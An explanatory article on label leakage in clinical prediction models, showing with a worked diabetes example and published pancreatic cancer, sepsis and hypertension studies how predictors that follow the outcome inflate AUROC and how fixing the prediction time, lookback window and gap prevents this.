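# Label leakage in clinical prediction: finding and excluding predictors that are consequences of the outcome

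## What label leakage means in health data

Label leakage is an error in which a predictive model's inputs contain information about the outcome that will not be available when the model is used, so the model performs better in testing than in practice. Health data are prone to it because a diagnosis leads to prescriptions, referrals, repeat tests and dietary advice, all of which can be recorded in the same file as the diagnosis.

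Suppose an analyst uses the records of 10,000 adults to build a model that predicts diabetes. Each record lists age, weight, blood pressure and current medicines, and notes whether the person has diabetes. The model identifies a large share of the people with diabetes and raises hardly any false alarms. Its strongest input is insulin, because nearly everyone who injects insulin has diabetes. But doctors prescribed the insulin because of the diabetes. In a clinic where nobody has been tested yet, no one takes insulin, so the model loses its strongest input.

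### The terms

Predicting who will develop type 2 diabetes in the five years after a check-up is a harder problem, and describing it requires a few exact terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The health event or state to predict | The person develops type 2 diabetes |
| Label | How the data record the outcome | A diabetes diagnosis code in the file |
| Predictor (feature) | A variable that the model receives as input | Waist size |
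| Prediction time | The moment at which the model has to give its prediction for a person | A check-up on 1 March 2024 |
| Horizon | The period after the prediction time in which the outcome counts | The five years from that check-up |
| Prevalent case | A person who already has the condition at the prediction time | Someone who has had diabetes since 2019 |
| Incident case | A person who develops the condition afterwards | Someone who develops diabetes in 2026 |
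| AUROC | The probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | At 0.80, the person with diabetes gets the higher score in 80 of 100 such pairs |

The label in a health record differs from the patient's actual outcome more often than one might expect. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) points out that a pneumonia code may mean only that doctors screened the patient for pneumonia. Prevalent and incident cases are hard to tell apart for a similar reason. If a person's diabetes began in 2022 but a doctor first found it in 2025, the data show a prevalent case as an incident one. Such cases cause much of the difficulty with leakage.

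The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only how well a model ranks cases, so halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged. Claudia Perlich, a data scientist who had won several prediction contests, therefore advised students to check separately whether the probabilities are accurate, according to the lecture notes in mathbabe's *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (2012).

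### What the data reveal about the order of events

Whether a variable leaks depends largely on the order of events, and the common kinds of health data differ greatly in how clearly they show that order. In a cohort study, researchers measure a group of people at the start and then follow them for years, so the initial measurements precede any diagnosis made during follow-up. The disease may still have begun before those measurements. Type 2 diabetes, for example, can go unnoticed for years.

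A cross-sectional survey collects all its answers at one time. A respondent with diabetes who eats little sugar may have changed diet on a doctor's advice or may always have eaten that way. Analysis of the answers cannot show which is true unless the questionnaire includes the age at diagnosis and the date of the change.

Nearly every entry in a health record has a date, but the date often shows when the paperwork was done. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 92 published models that predicted an event within a hospital stay, and found that 37 used that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs. Hospitals use these codes for billing, and staff can revise them during the stay and finalise them only after discharge. All 92 models drew on a public hospital database whose documentation warns against using the codes this way. Older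 contest data had no precise time stamps. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), who won a 2008 contest on hospital pneumonia, warned in *Medical Data Mining* that without time stamps a model could pick up effects instead of causes. Labels can also come from the wrong time. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) audited chest X-ray data in which each patient's labels came from a single admission, so most images carried the diagnoses of a different admission, occasionally a later one.

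### Four relations between a variable and the outcome

For any disease, it matters both when it began and when someone recognised it. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) represents the underlying process as a chain, C → Z → E, in which causes C lead to a condition Z, which leads to effects E. Clinicians rarely see any of these directly. They record observations, such as test results and prescriptions, and local habits shape what they choose to observe. A column in a data table can therefore relate to the outcome in several ways, four of which are worth separating.

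It may be a label-defining variable, one that somebody used to decide whether the label is positive. Doctors diagnose diabetes partly from HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months, with a usual threshold of 6.5%. If the analyst marks everyone at or above 6.5% as a case and leaves the same HbA1c value among the predictors, the model has only to rediscover the threshold. Questionnaires produce the same situation. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, examined data in which a rule turns the questionnaire answers into the label, so that the answers contain the label exactly in the toddler version. (The label there is also a screening result, which is some way from a confirmed diagnosis of autism.)

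A post-diagnostic marker exists because someone has suspected or recognised the condition. For diabetes, examples include insulin, a photograph of the retina to look for diabetic eye damage, and a referral to a dietitian. Despite the name, such a marker can appear before the diagnosis, as when a doctor orders a glucose test on a hunch days earlier. The 2018 review describes a version of this problem in models that process entire records, where the clinicians' initial hypotheses may already contain the final diagnosis. Such a model would only be confirming that the clinicians' diagnosis matched their earlier hypothesis.

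An early sign is caused by the disease itself and can appear before diagnosis. High blood sugar, for example, makes people thirsty and tired, and some lose weight, months or years before anyone tests them. Post-diagnostic markers appear only after diagnosis, but people often lump them together with early signs because both are, loosely, effects of the disease.

The remaining predictors are causes or background markers of the outcome, such as age, family history, long-standing obesity, or neighbourhood. Neighbourhood may not cause the outcome itself, but it is associated with things that do.

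A variable's relation to the label can depend on when it was measured. If the label is a diagnosis code for type 2 diabetes, an HbA1c of 6.1% from two years before the diagnosis is an early sign, while the reading the doctor used to make the diagnosis is label-defining. Body weight is harder to classify because obesity helps to cause type 2 diabetes, untreated diabetes can reduce weight, and insulin treatment can increase it again. A single column of weights may therefore mix causes, early signs and post-diagnostic markers, depending on when each person was weighed.

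### The dispute over what counts as leakage

Writers on the subject agree that the insulin in the analyst's first model was leakage, but they disagree about why. The reason one accepts determines whether early signs of the outcome also count as leakage.

Under what may be called the consequence definition, a variable leaks when the outcome produced it. Chiavegatto Filho, De Moraes Batista and dos Santos (2021), responding in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* to a model that predicted hypertension partly from blood-pressure drugs, describe a leaking feature as "a consequence of the outcome that is being predicted". Perlich's lecture gives a weaker version of this idea, that leakage is often "an artifact of reversing cause and effect". *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) uses a broader definition,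 which includes both "direct leakage" from parts of the disease definition and "proxy leakage" from features that correlate with the diagnostic criteria. Applied strictly, the proxy category would make most good predictors of kidney disease suspect.

Under the availability definition, an association need not be causal to be legitimate, but the model's user must be able to exploit it. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". For predictions about the future, legitimacy depends mostly on time, a case that Rosset and Perlich had already described in their 2009 paper. A model uses a person's predictors x at time t(x) to predict an outcome y that is settled later, at t(x) + Δt. To avoid leakage, the analyst must make sure that every value in x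 dates from t(x) or before, and that no later event has altered it. Clinical modellers call this the "no time machine" rule.

The consequence and availability definitions agree for most variables, but they can disagree about early symptoms of an undiagnosed disease. Suppose a 52-year-old woman tells her doctor in January 2024 that she is always tired, and the doctor records it. The model runs at her check-up on 1 March. In September a blood test shows diabetes, and a diagnosis code is added to her file. Assume that high blood sugar caused the tiredness. Under the consequence definition, the tiredness must be excluded because the disease produced it. Under the availability definition, it can be kept because the note was in her file on 1 March and the next patient's file may well contain a similar one.

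Part of the disagreement is over what "outcome" means. A patient's tiredness before a September diagnosis is a consequence of the disease but not of the diagnosis, so whether it is a consequence of the outcome depends on which of the two "outcome" refers to. The distinction did not matter for Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues, because a blood-pressure drug ordinarily follows both the disease and its diagnosis.

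Although the consequence definition excludes too many predictors for some purposes, a rule based only on time admits some that it shouldn't. Suppose the woman had already been taking insulin on 1 March. The entry was in her file, so the time rule would allow it, but the model would only be predicting a diagnosis that she and her doctor already knew. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, make this point about the hypertension drugs: if the prescription is already known, predicting the disease is trivial. The word "legitimately" in the 2012 definition therefore has to cover more than dates. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) also argues that clinical models need more nuance than the time rule, and proposes considering the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions.

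Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an in-between case. Antibiotics in the record show that doctors are already treating it. Fever and a fast pulse may come before anyone enters the formal label, so a check on timing would not exclude them. Lasko and colleagues still treat them as a subtler leak, because by then the sepsis may be obvious at the bedside and predicting it less useful. Whether this counts as leakage is debatable, but it is certainly a defect in a model meant to give early warning.

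A patient's identification number can be leakage or a legitimate predictor. In a 2008 breast-cancer contest, 36% of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000 had a malignancy, compared with 1% of the 414 with numbers between 100,000 and 500,000. Rosset and colleagues used the number to help win, then asked whether a model in real use could rely on it. The number would be leakage if a woman's cancer determined which group she was in. If the groups were instead places with different cancer rates, a model could use it, although a more direct measure of the difference would be better.

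Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) report in *Don't Push the Button!* that the field has no widely shared formal definition of leakage. In their notation, a feature x is spurious for a task T, written Spurious_T(x, y), when it carries unintended or shortcut information about the label y in that task. The same feature may be sound for another task. For example, the background of a photograph is a shortcut if the task is to name the object in front, but good evidence if the task is to tell day from night.

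Whether to include the woman's tiredness should also depend on the model's intended use. A clinic choosing people for a blood test this month should keep it, since the aim is to find undiagnosed disease. For a health service that wants to offer prevention to people who are still well, tiredness is a problem because it helps the model find people who are already ill. The measured accuracy then doesn't show how well the model predicts diabetes in people who don't yet have it. A researcher looking for causes of diabetes should leave tiredness out, or risk reporting it as a risk factor when the disease came first, an error that epidemiologists call reverse causation. Insulin is an unsuitable predictor for all three uses.

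The consequence definition is still of some use when dates are missing. In a cross-sectional survey, nobody can check what information was available when, so the cautious choice is to drop every predictor that the disease might have produced. The model then loses some accuracy that it could legitimately have had.

### Other forms of leakage

Leakage can also occur when every predictor is legitimate. Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into three groups containing eight types. Four types concern poor separation between the training data, used to fit the model, and the test data, held back to evaluate it: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together (filling in missing values, for instance), selecting predictors on both together, and leaving duplicates across the two. Three concern a test set that does not match the scientific claim, because it predates the training data, shares patients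 with it or comes from a biased sample. In the chest X-ray data, each of the 6,074 patients with several images had the same labels and record variables on every image, so splitting by image put the same labels and variables in both the training and test data. Apicella and colleagues object that a biased sample distorts the evaluation without leaking anything, which seems right as a matter of terminology, though the reported accuracy is wrong either way. The eighth type, illegitimate predictors, forms its own group. Kapoor and Narayanan did not subdivide it because judging legitimacy takes domain knowledge and depends on the problem. Their 2023 survey counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Most of those fields are medical, and in AI Snake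 Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* they suggest this is because medical researchers seem to put more effort into checking one another's published work. They suspect that the total is a vast underestimate.

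## How a consequence of the outcome raises measured accuracy

Three numbers are enough to calculate how much a variable like insulin, in the analyst's first model, adds to the AUROC. They are the share s of cases in which a drug flag (a yes/no column for one medicine) is present, the share f of non-cases in which it is present, and the AUROC A that the model reaches without it.

The figures in the running example are invented. A file holds 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are recorded cases. The drug flag is present in 400 of the cases and 90 of the 9,000 non-cases, so s is 0.4 and f is 0.01. Those 90 take the medicine for another condition. Suppose the other predictors together give A = 0.70.

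### Four kinds of pair

The AUROC is an average over all pairs of one case and one non-case. Each pair scores 1 if the case has the higher value, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise (Hanley and McNeil, 1982, *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*). If the people are divided into groups, the AUROC equals the average of the AUROCs for each combination of case group and non-case group, weighted by the number of pairs in each. Kallus and Zhou (2019) prove this in general form in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the formula for two groups.

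Here the two groups are the people with the flag and the people without it. The derivation assumes that the model ranks everyone with the flag above everyone without it, and that its other predictors work equally well in both groups, so the AUROC within each group is A. The example has 1,000 × 9,000 = 9 million pairs.

| Case | Non-case | Share of all pairs | Pairs in the example | Chance that the case ranks higher |
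|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | No flag | s(1 − f) | 3,564,000 | 1 |
| Flag | Flag | sf | 36,000 | A |
| No flag | No flag | (1 − s)(1 − f) | 5,346,000 | A |
| No flag | Flag | (1 − s)f | 54,000 | 0 |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives

AUROC with the flag = s(1 − f) + A[sf + (1 − s)(1 − f)].

In the example, the AUROC is 0.396 + 0.70 × 0.598, or about 0.81. If only a tenth of the cases took the drug (s = 0.1), it would be about 0.72, and an analyst could easily attribute the rise to a slightly better model. With s = 0.8, it would be about 0.94.

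Assuming that flagged people rank first is reasonable here, because the drug multiplies the odds of being a case by 66 and the other predictors, which together reach an AUROC of only 0.70, seldom make two people's odds differ by that much. For a weak flag the assumption would be wrong, and ranking flagged people first could lower the AUROC.

Subtracting A from the formula gives the net gain, s(1 − f)(1 − A) − (1 − s)fA. The first term is the share of pairs, each with a flagged case and an unflagged non-case, that the model ranks correctly only because of the flag. The second is the share, each with an unflagged case and a flagged non-case, that it ranks wrongly only because of the flag. In the example these terms are 0.119 and 0.004. The weaker the original model, the more it gains. The same flag raises a model no better than chance (A = 0.5) to about 0.70, but raises one that already had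 0.90 only to 0.93.

*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* reports a similar jump. Adding a set of longitudinal variables raised the AUROC from 0.754 to 0.811 among 7,188 men, 879 of whom developed hypertension. The whole gain came from one variable, a class that summarised each man's blood-pressure history, including his status during the period when the researchers were counting outcomes. Without that variable, the AUROC was 0.753. The researchers excluded the higher figure from their comparison of baseline models.

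### Predicted risks and new cases

Removing the 490 people who take the drug leaves 9,510 people, 600 of them cases. None has the flag, so s and f are both zero, the formula returns A, and the AUROC is 0.70 again. The model never ranked untreated people better than that. An overall AUROC can hide this. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives a six-person example in which the overall AUROC is 0.89 although the model does no better than chance within one of the two groups.

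On real data, the fall after such a removal is harder to interpret. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* retested its models on patients who had not received the relevant treatment in the previous 48 hours. The AUROC fell for nearly every algorithm and treatment, typically by less than 0.05. The researchers suspect label leakage through entries that appear once treatment starts, but they also expect untreated patients to be harder to diagnose. In the invented example, the flag explains the whole fall because the other predictors are assumed to work equally well in both groups.

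The flag also distorts the predicted risks. Of the 490 people on the drug, 400 are cases, or 82%. Of the 9,510 others, 600 are cases, or 6.3%. A well-calibrated model will predict these average risks for the two groups, which is correct for this file. But if a clinic then uses the model on untested people, 10% of whom have the condition, every flag will be empty and the average predicted risk will be a little over 6%. The prediction is too low because not taking the drug was evidence of being healthy only in the original file, where doctors had already treated 40% of the cases.

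Local prescribing habits determine the size of this error. If doctors in the original file had treated 80% of the cases, the risk for someone without the drug would have been 2.2%, with the same amount of disease in the population. *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the general problem using two predictors of Alzheimer's disease. A gene variant, APOE ε4, helps to cause the disease, so the risk among carriers need not change when a model moves to a population with more carriers. Raised tau protein in the spinal fluid is an effect of the disease. The share of people with raised tau who have Alzheimer's depends on how common each is, and it will probably differ between populations even if the biology is identical.

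For a clinic that wants to find undiagnosed disease, the flag is most harmful at the top of the list. Suppose the 600 cases without the drug are people whose condition no doctor had recognised when the flag was recorded, and the clinic can invite 500 people for a test. In the last two rows of the table, scores from the other predictors are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal spread, one for cases and one for non-cases.

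| | Model with the flag | Model without the flag |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC among all 10,000 people | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| AUROC among the 9,510 people without the drug | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cases among the 500 highest scores | about 404 | about 153 |
| Unrecognised cases among them | about 4 | about 92 |

The 490 people on the drug take up all but ten places on the list. The model with the higher AUROC finds more than twice as many cases, but nearly all of them are already being treated, and it misses almost everyone the clinic was looking for.

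### Why automatic selection prefers such variables

Many analysts use software to select predictors, commonly by scoring each variable on how well it predicts the label and keeping the best. The drug flag alone has an AUROC of 0.695 (counting ties as half), about as high as all the other predictors together. An ordinary risk factor, present in 60% of cases and 40% of non-cases, reaches 0.60, so the software will select the flag first. When Ramadan and colleagues trained models on diagnosis codes to predict death in hospital, the most important codes included brain death and an encounter for palliative care, neither of which is available early enough to be useful.

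A more careful selection method would also keep the flag, and a theorem explains why. The Markov blanket of an outcome is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes every other measured variable uninformative about the outcome. Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003), in *Towards Principled Feature Selection*, connected this set with an earlier definition of feature relevance. Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2010), in *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection*, state the theorem that the blanket is the best set of predictors if the learning method can learn the probability of the outcome given the blanket, and the aim is to estimate that probability perfectly from as few variables as possible.

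In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, the outcome's Markov blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. This holds when the independences in the data match the diagram exactly, a condition known as faithfulness. In *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection*, Yu, Liu and Li (2018) give the example of lung cancer, where smoking and genetics are causes and coughing and fatigue are effects. Allergy is also in the blanket because it causes coughing. In their diagram, knowing only that someone has an allergy gives a doctor no information about lung cancer, but a cough is weaker evidence of cancer in someone who has an allergy.

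If the label is a recorded diagnosis, a prescription that follows the diagnosis is one of its direct effects, so the drug flag is in the label's Markov blanket. The other condition for which the 90 non-cases take the drug is also in the blanket, if the file records it, because it helps to distinguish them from the 400 cases. One leaking variable can thus bring in another that is useful only for interpreting the leak. Yu and colleagues show that causal and ordinary feature selection methods both aim to find the blanket and differ in how closely they approximate it, so changing the algorithm does not solve the problem.

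Using only the direct causes of an outcome as predictors can make a model less well calibrated. Piccininni and colleagues simulated 100,000 datasets, each with 25 variables and 10,000 observations, and fitted several models to each. Models that used the outcome's Markov blanket, which includes its effects, needed four predictors on average and had a mean calibration error of 0.0188, against 0.0222 for models that used only the direct causes. The causes-only model was no better calibrated in 92% of the datasets where the two could be compared. The differences are small and the simulated relationships were all simple, but the results suggest that early signs of disease can improve prediction because they are effects of the disease. The *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* interprets the same paper as a rule to choose only causes and never consequences.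 Piccininni and colleagues do argue that a model built on causes is likely to work better in other populations, but for prediction within one population their simulations favour the Markov blanket, effects included.

The theorem does not justify keeping the drug flag, however, because it concerns the distribution of the data at hand and does not consider when each value was recorded. A blanket computed from a file in which 40% of cases take the drug is optimal for people like those in the file. If the flag is always empty when the model is used, the distribution is different, and so is the optimal set. An analyst therefore has to delete the columns that will be unavailable at prediction time before running any selection. The blanket of the remaining columns is then a sensible target, and it can still include an effect such as fatigue if patients report it before the prediction is made.

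### Why held-out data do not reveal the problem

Analysts hold back test data mainly to detect overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in the training rows that disappear in new ones. The link between the drug and the diagnosis is real, so it also appears in the test data. If the analyst sets aside a random fifth of the example file, the test set will contain about 200 cases, 80 of them on the drug, and 1,800 non-cases, 18 of them on the drug. The shares s and f are the same as before, so the AUROC is again about 0.81. Cross-validation, which repeats the split until every row has been test data once, averages several estimates of the same inflated number. A larger file makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the inflation.

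Korkmaz (2026) demonstrates this in *bioLeak* with simulated data on 40 people, each measured three times. The predictors were mostly noise, and each split kept all of a person's measurements together, as good practice requires. The cross-validated AUROC was 0.54. It rose to 0.92 when Korkmaz added a column with each person's share of positive labels and reran the same splits.

The mistakes that careful splitting does prevent often raise accuracy less. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reports 600 paired comparisons. On average, copying some test rows into the training data raised the AUROC by 0.015, choosing features with the test labels included raised it by 0.019, and replacing categories with label averages computed on the whole file raised it by 0.024. Computing scaling factors or filling in missing values from the whole file changed almost nothing. *Which Leakage Types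 Matter?* (Roth, 2026) likewise reports changes of at most 0.005 from that kind of preprocessing across 2,047 datasets. Sharma deliberately left out proxies for the label and measurements taken after the outcome. The blood-pressure variable in the Australian cohort raised the AUROC on held-out rows by 0.057, more than twice the largest of Sharma's averages.

Later patients are a harder test, but a model that relies on a drug flag can still do well on them. The hypertension model that Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues criticised had done well on unseen data from the following year, when doctors were still prescribing the same drugs to the same kind of patient. Testing in other hospitals may not expose the leak either. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends holding out whole centres when a model might be relying on quirks of a particular centre or device, which works because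 the quirks differ between centres. But insulin follows a diagnosis of diabetes almost everywhere, so the accuracy of a model that depends on it could look stable from one hospital to the next.

Switching to a stronger model does not expose the flag as a leak, because the stronger model uses it too. Lasko and colleagues point out that an algorithm cannot distinguish patterns of disease from patterns of care and "uses all available patterns" to predict the label. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares ten models, which all scored about 0.89 and all lost about 0.05 without two post-diagnostic markers. The formula gives a reason to expect this agreement, because a better algorithm can raise A but not s(1 − f), which depends only on who takes the drug. The flag also makes real improvements look smaller. If the analyst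 finds better predictors and raises A from 0.70 to 0.75, the reported AUROC rises only from 0.81 to 0.84.

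## Fixing the moment of prediction and checking what was known by then

Held-out data and better algorithms won't expose a leaking column, so someone has to judge each column against the date of prediction. A glucose result from 10 March is a fair predictor for a model that runs on 1 April but a leak for one that runs on 1 March. The audit therefore starts with writing down the prediction question, before anyone looks at the variables. According to *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of models for critically ill children, researchers in good studies consistently state, justify and enforce the prediction time and the gap before the outcome.

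### Writing down the prediction question

The question specifies who is eligible, when the model gives its prediction, what someone will do with the result, which outcome counts and over what horizon. Two more entries limit the data. The lookback window is the period before the prediction time that the predictors come from, and the gap is a period left out between the last predictor measurement and the first counted outcome. The table fills in these entries for an invented diabetes model and a real model of pancreatic cancer risk. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (*Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, 2026) tested the pancreatic cancer model on the records of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, which both insures and treats its members.

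| Entry | Diabetes model (invented) | Pancreatic cancer model (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Adults aged 40 to 74 without diabetes, registered with the clinic for at least two years | Members aged 50 to 84 with a year of prior enrolment and pharmacy cover, and no earlier pancreatic cancer |
| Prediction time | Check-up on 1 March 2024 | A clinic visit |
| Decision | Whom to offer a prevention course | Whom to offer imaging and a blood test |
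| Outcome | First diagnosis of type 2 diabetes | First diagnosis of the most common type of pancreatic cancer |
| Horizon | To 1 March 2029 | 18 months |
| Lookback window | Two years | Six months for abdominal pain, one year for changes in weight and in a liver enzyme |
| Gap | Six months | None |

The decision in the right-hand column comes from a pilot by the same research group. Wu, Luong and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of risk prediction models using electronic health data*, invited people whose estimated 18-month risk of pancreatic cancer was at least 1% for a scan and a blood test for the tumour marker CA19-9. The researchers were looking for unsuspected cancers, so they excluded everyone with a history or an active suspicion of the disease. An analyst who wrote down only "predict pancreatic cancer" would have had no reason to exclude these people.

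A clinic visit makes a good prediction time because clinicians can identify it when they use the model, whereas the date six months before diagnosis is known only after the diagnosis. Many patients had several qualifying visits, so Chen and colleagues chose one of them at random. If they had taken each case's last visit before the diagnosis, much of the data would have come from weeks when doctors were already investigating. They also simulated routine use by running the model on 53 weekly batches of about 190,000 patients.

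### Prevalent cases and the lookback window

Before fitting a model, the analyst should remove people who already have the condition at the prediction time. For the diabetes model, that means anyone with an earlier diabetes code, HbA1c of 6.5% or more, or insulin prescription. Insulin is a bad predictor but an excellent way to identify these people, and the insulin column is nearly empty once they are removed. The search may use only entries from before the prediction time, because a clinic using the model would not have the results of later tests.

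The search also needs to cover enough of the patient's history. Someone who has had diabetes since 2015 but joined the clinic last month will get a first diabetes code there at the next visit and be wrongly counted as a new case. Chen and colleagues required a year of prior enrolment, which reduces this error, but a year may be too short for a condition that doctors do not code at every visit.

Repeated codes cause similar trouble when the outcome can happen more than once. *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes* describes how a code entered at a follow-up appointment can refer to an attempt that is already among the predictors, so that the model predicts an event from itself. To find out when a second code marks a new attempt, reviewers read the charts of a sample of 300 patients with two codes no more than 90 days apart.

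A diagnosis code does not always mark a case of the disease. Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, trained models on the histories of Danish hospital patients and US military veterans. Only 32.4% of the veterans with a pancreatic cancer code appeared in the veterans' cancer registry. Staff had sometimes used the code for a screening visit or to note a past cancer, so a patient's first code could mean a suspicion or an old illness. For the veterans, the researchers kept only cases with both a code and a registry entry.

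A longer lookback window captures more prevalent cases and supplies more predictors, but fewer people have records that go back that far. The contents of the records may also change over that period. The Danish registry holds inpatient stays from 1977 but outpatient and emergency visits only from 1995, so a person with no entries for 1985 may still have had outpatient or emergency care that year, which is less likely for a person with no entries for 2005.

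The observation window should have the same length for everyone, or the length of the record itself becomes a predictor. Among the veterans studied in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (Zheng, Khan and colleagues, 2025), people who developed the cancer had a median of 195 diagnosis entries, compared with 82 for the rest. Part of that difference is real, because sicker people see doctors more often. Part of it may come from how the researchers assembled the two groups, and a model cannot separate these causes.

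### How much accuracy depends on the last months

A gap between predictors and outcomes is useful because records from the weeks before a diagnosis often contain signs of it. In the diabetes model, predictors stop on 1 March 2024 and outcomes start to count on 1 September. The tired woman whose blood test shows diabetes in late September is still a case, but someone diagnosed in June is excluded from the evaluation. The clinic will not know in March who the excluded people are, so the model will score them too. Accuracy measured with this gap therefore applies only to people whose disease would otherwise have gone undiagnosed for at least six months.

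Placido and colleagues measured the effect in 6.2 million Danish patients, of whom 23,985 had pancreatic cancer. Their model used the sequence and dates of each person's diagnosis codes to predict cancer within the next 36 months. They then retrained it without the codes from the last months before each cancer diagnosis.

| Codes left out before diagnosis | AUROC, cancer within 36 months |
|---|---|
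| None | 0.879 |
| Last 3 months | 0.843 |
| Last 6 months | 0.829 |
| Last 12 months | 0.827 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.83 for three months.) The cases had about four codes each in the three months before diagnosis, against about one in the three months before that. The codes that contributed most to predictions made shortly before diagnosis included jaundice, abdominal pain, weight loss and tumours of the digestive organs. Jaundice is an early sign, and a doctor who saw it would already think of pancreatic cancer. A code for a digestive tumour may record the cancer itself under a vaguer name, which would make it almost a copy of the label. Type 2 diabetes contributed more to predictions made longer before diagnosis.

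The model lost much more accuracy among the people it ranked highest than the fall of 0.036 suggests. Out of a million people over 50, the 1,000 with the highest predicted risk would include about 320 who developed the cancer within a year if the model used all codes, but about 70 if it left out those from the last three months. Placido and colleagues treat the 70 as a conservative estimate of the patients whom doctors would not otherwise have picked out, and it is the relevant figure for a surveillance programme with 1,000 places.

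In *Mitigation of outcome conflation in predicting patient outcomes using electronic health records*, Reincke and Aghaeepour confirmed the model's accuracy in 2.3 million other patients but found that its scores were also higher in patients with ovarian cancer, so the outcome was less specific than its name suggested.

Zheng and colleagues, from the same group, extended the method to prescriptions, using the records of 15.9 million veterans. With the last three months excluded, the combined model's AUROC for cancer within 36 months was 0.822, against 0.789 with diagnoses alone and 0.763 with prescriptions alone. They recommend training on all the codes, including those from the last days, but reporting accuracy with the last three months excluded, because obvious and subtle signs overlap in time and a clinical tool should respond to jaundice even if any doctor would.

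That is sensible when the tool can flag as many people as it likes. If it fills a fixed number of places, the obvious patients will take them, as the insulin users did in the invented example, and it seems better to handle them through the eligibility criteria, as Wu and colleagues did. Leaving codes out of training does not solve the problem either. Among high-risk patients who went on to develop the cancer, only 37% did so more than 100 days after the prediction, even though the last three months of codes had been left out of training. The analyst should check that the gap also applies in testing.

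In *PANCDetect*, Jin, Guo and colleagues (2025) exclude the final months before diagnosis from every version of their model. They criticise the Danish model for including events from shortly before the diagnosis, although Placido and colleagues also reported results without them. On US insurance claims, the AUROC of *PANCDetect* was 0.812 with the last six months excluded and 0.735 with the last 60 excluded. The longer gaps also left fewer patients to learn from, so missing early signs don't account for the whole drop.

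The main drawback of a gap is that it reduces the number of usable cases. In *Early Detection of Pancreatic Cancer Using Multimodal Learning on Electronic Health Records* (2025), that number fell from 535 with a six-month gap to 418 with nine months and 372 with twelve.

No formula gives the right length for the gap, but researchers can fit the model with gaps of several lengths and see where accuracy stops falling. In the Danish data, accuracy barely changed between six and twelve months, which suggests that most traces of the diagnostic process lay in the last six months. But a flat curve does not show that the remaining predictors came before the disease. In slow diseases such as type 2 diabetes and dementia, a gap of a few months removes the traces of the diagnosis but leaves many early signs of the disease.

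### One variable under different uses

A written question also settles some disputes over single variables. In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, Davis and colleagues use real clinical models to illustrate both appropriate and inappropriate leakage. They consider three aspects, cadence, perspective and applicability. In the ordinary sense of the words, cadence is how often the model predicts, perspective is the point in a patient's care at which it predicts, and applicability is which patients the prediction is for.

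Whether a model can use catheter days, the time a patient has had a urinary catheter, depends on how often it makes predictions. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias because of their predictors. Most of those models were for use at or near catheter insertion or admission, yet their inputs included values that depended on later events. Seven final models used the total number of catheter days. In one study the infected patients had a catheter for 21 days and the others for 7, which made the total a strong predictor, but it could not be known on the first day. A model that runs again every morning can use the number of days so far, which is already in the record, but not the final total.

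Whether a model may use a predictor depends on the model's purpose as well as on when the predictor was recorded. Suppose a doctor worried about a patient's weight loss orders an abdominal scan on 1 March and the model runs on 2 March. The order is already in the record, so it passes any check on dates. A hospital may use it to rank patients already waiting for scans, but not in a model meant to alert doctors before they suspect anything, because the patients that model should find have no such order.

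Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish models' reliance on clinical judgment from leakage in the strict sense. They cite an analysis of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and the activity of care teams, without laboratory results or vital signs, came close to published models built on the full record. They propose choosing an observable event in advance, such as the first documented suspicion or the first relevant test order, and measuring accuracy only on predictions made before it. The choice of event can change the result. An early sepsis model scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 on those made before any sign that doctors were planning treatment. Even this test can overstate a model's accuracy, because doctors may suspect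 a condition long before they write it down.

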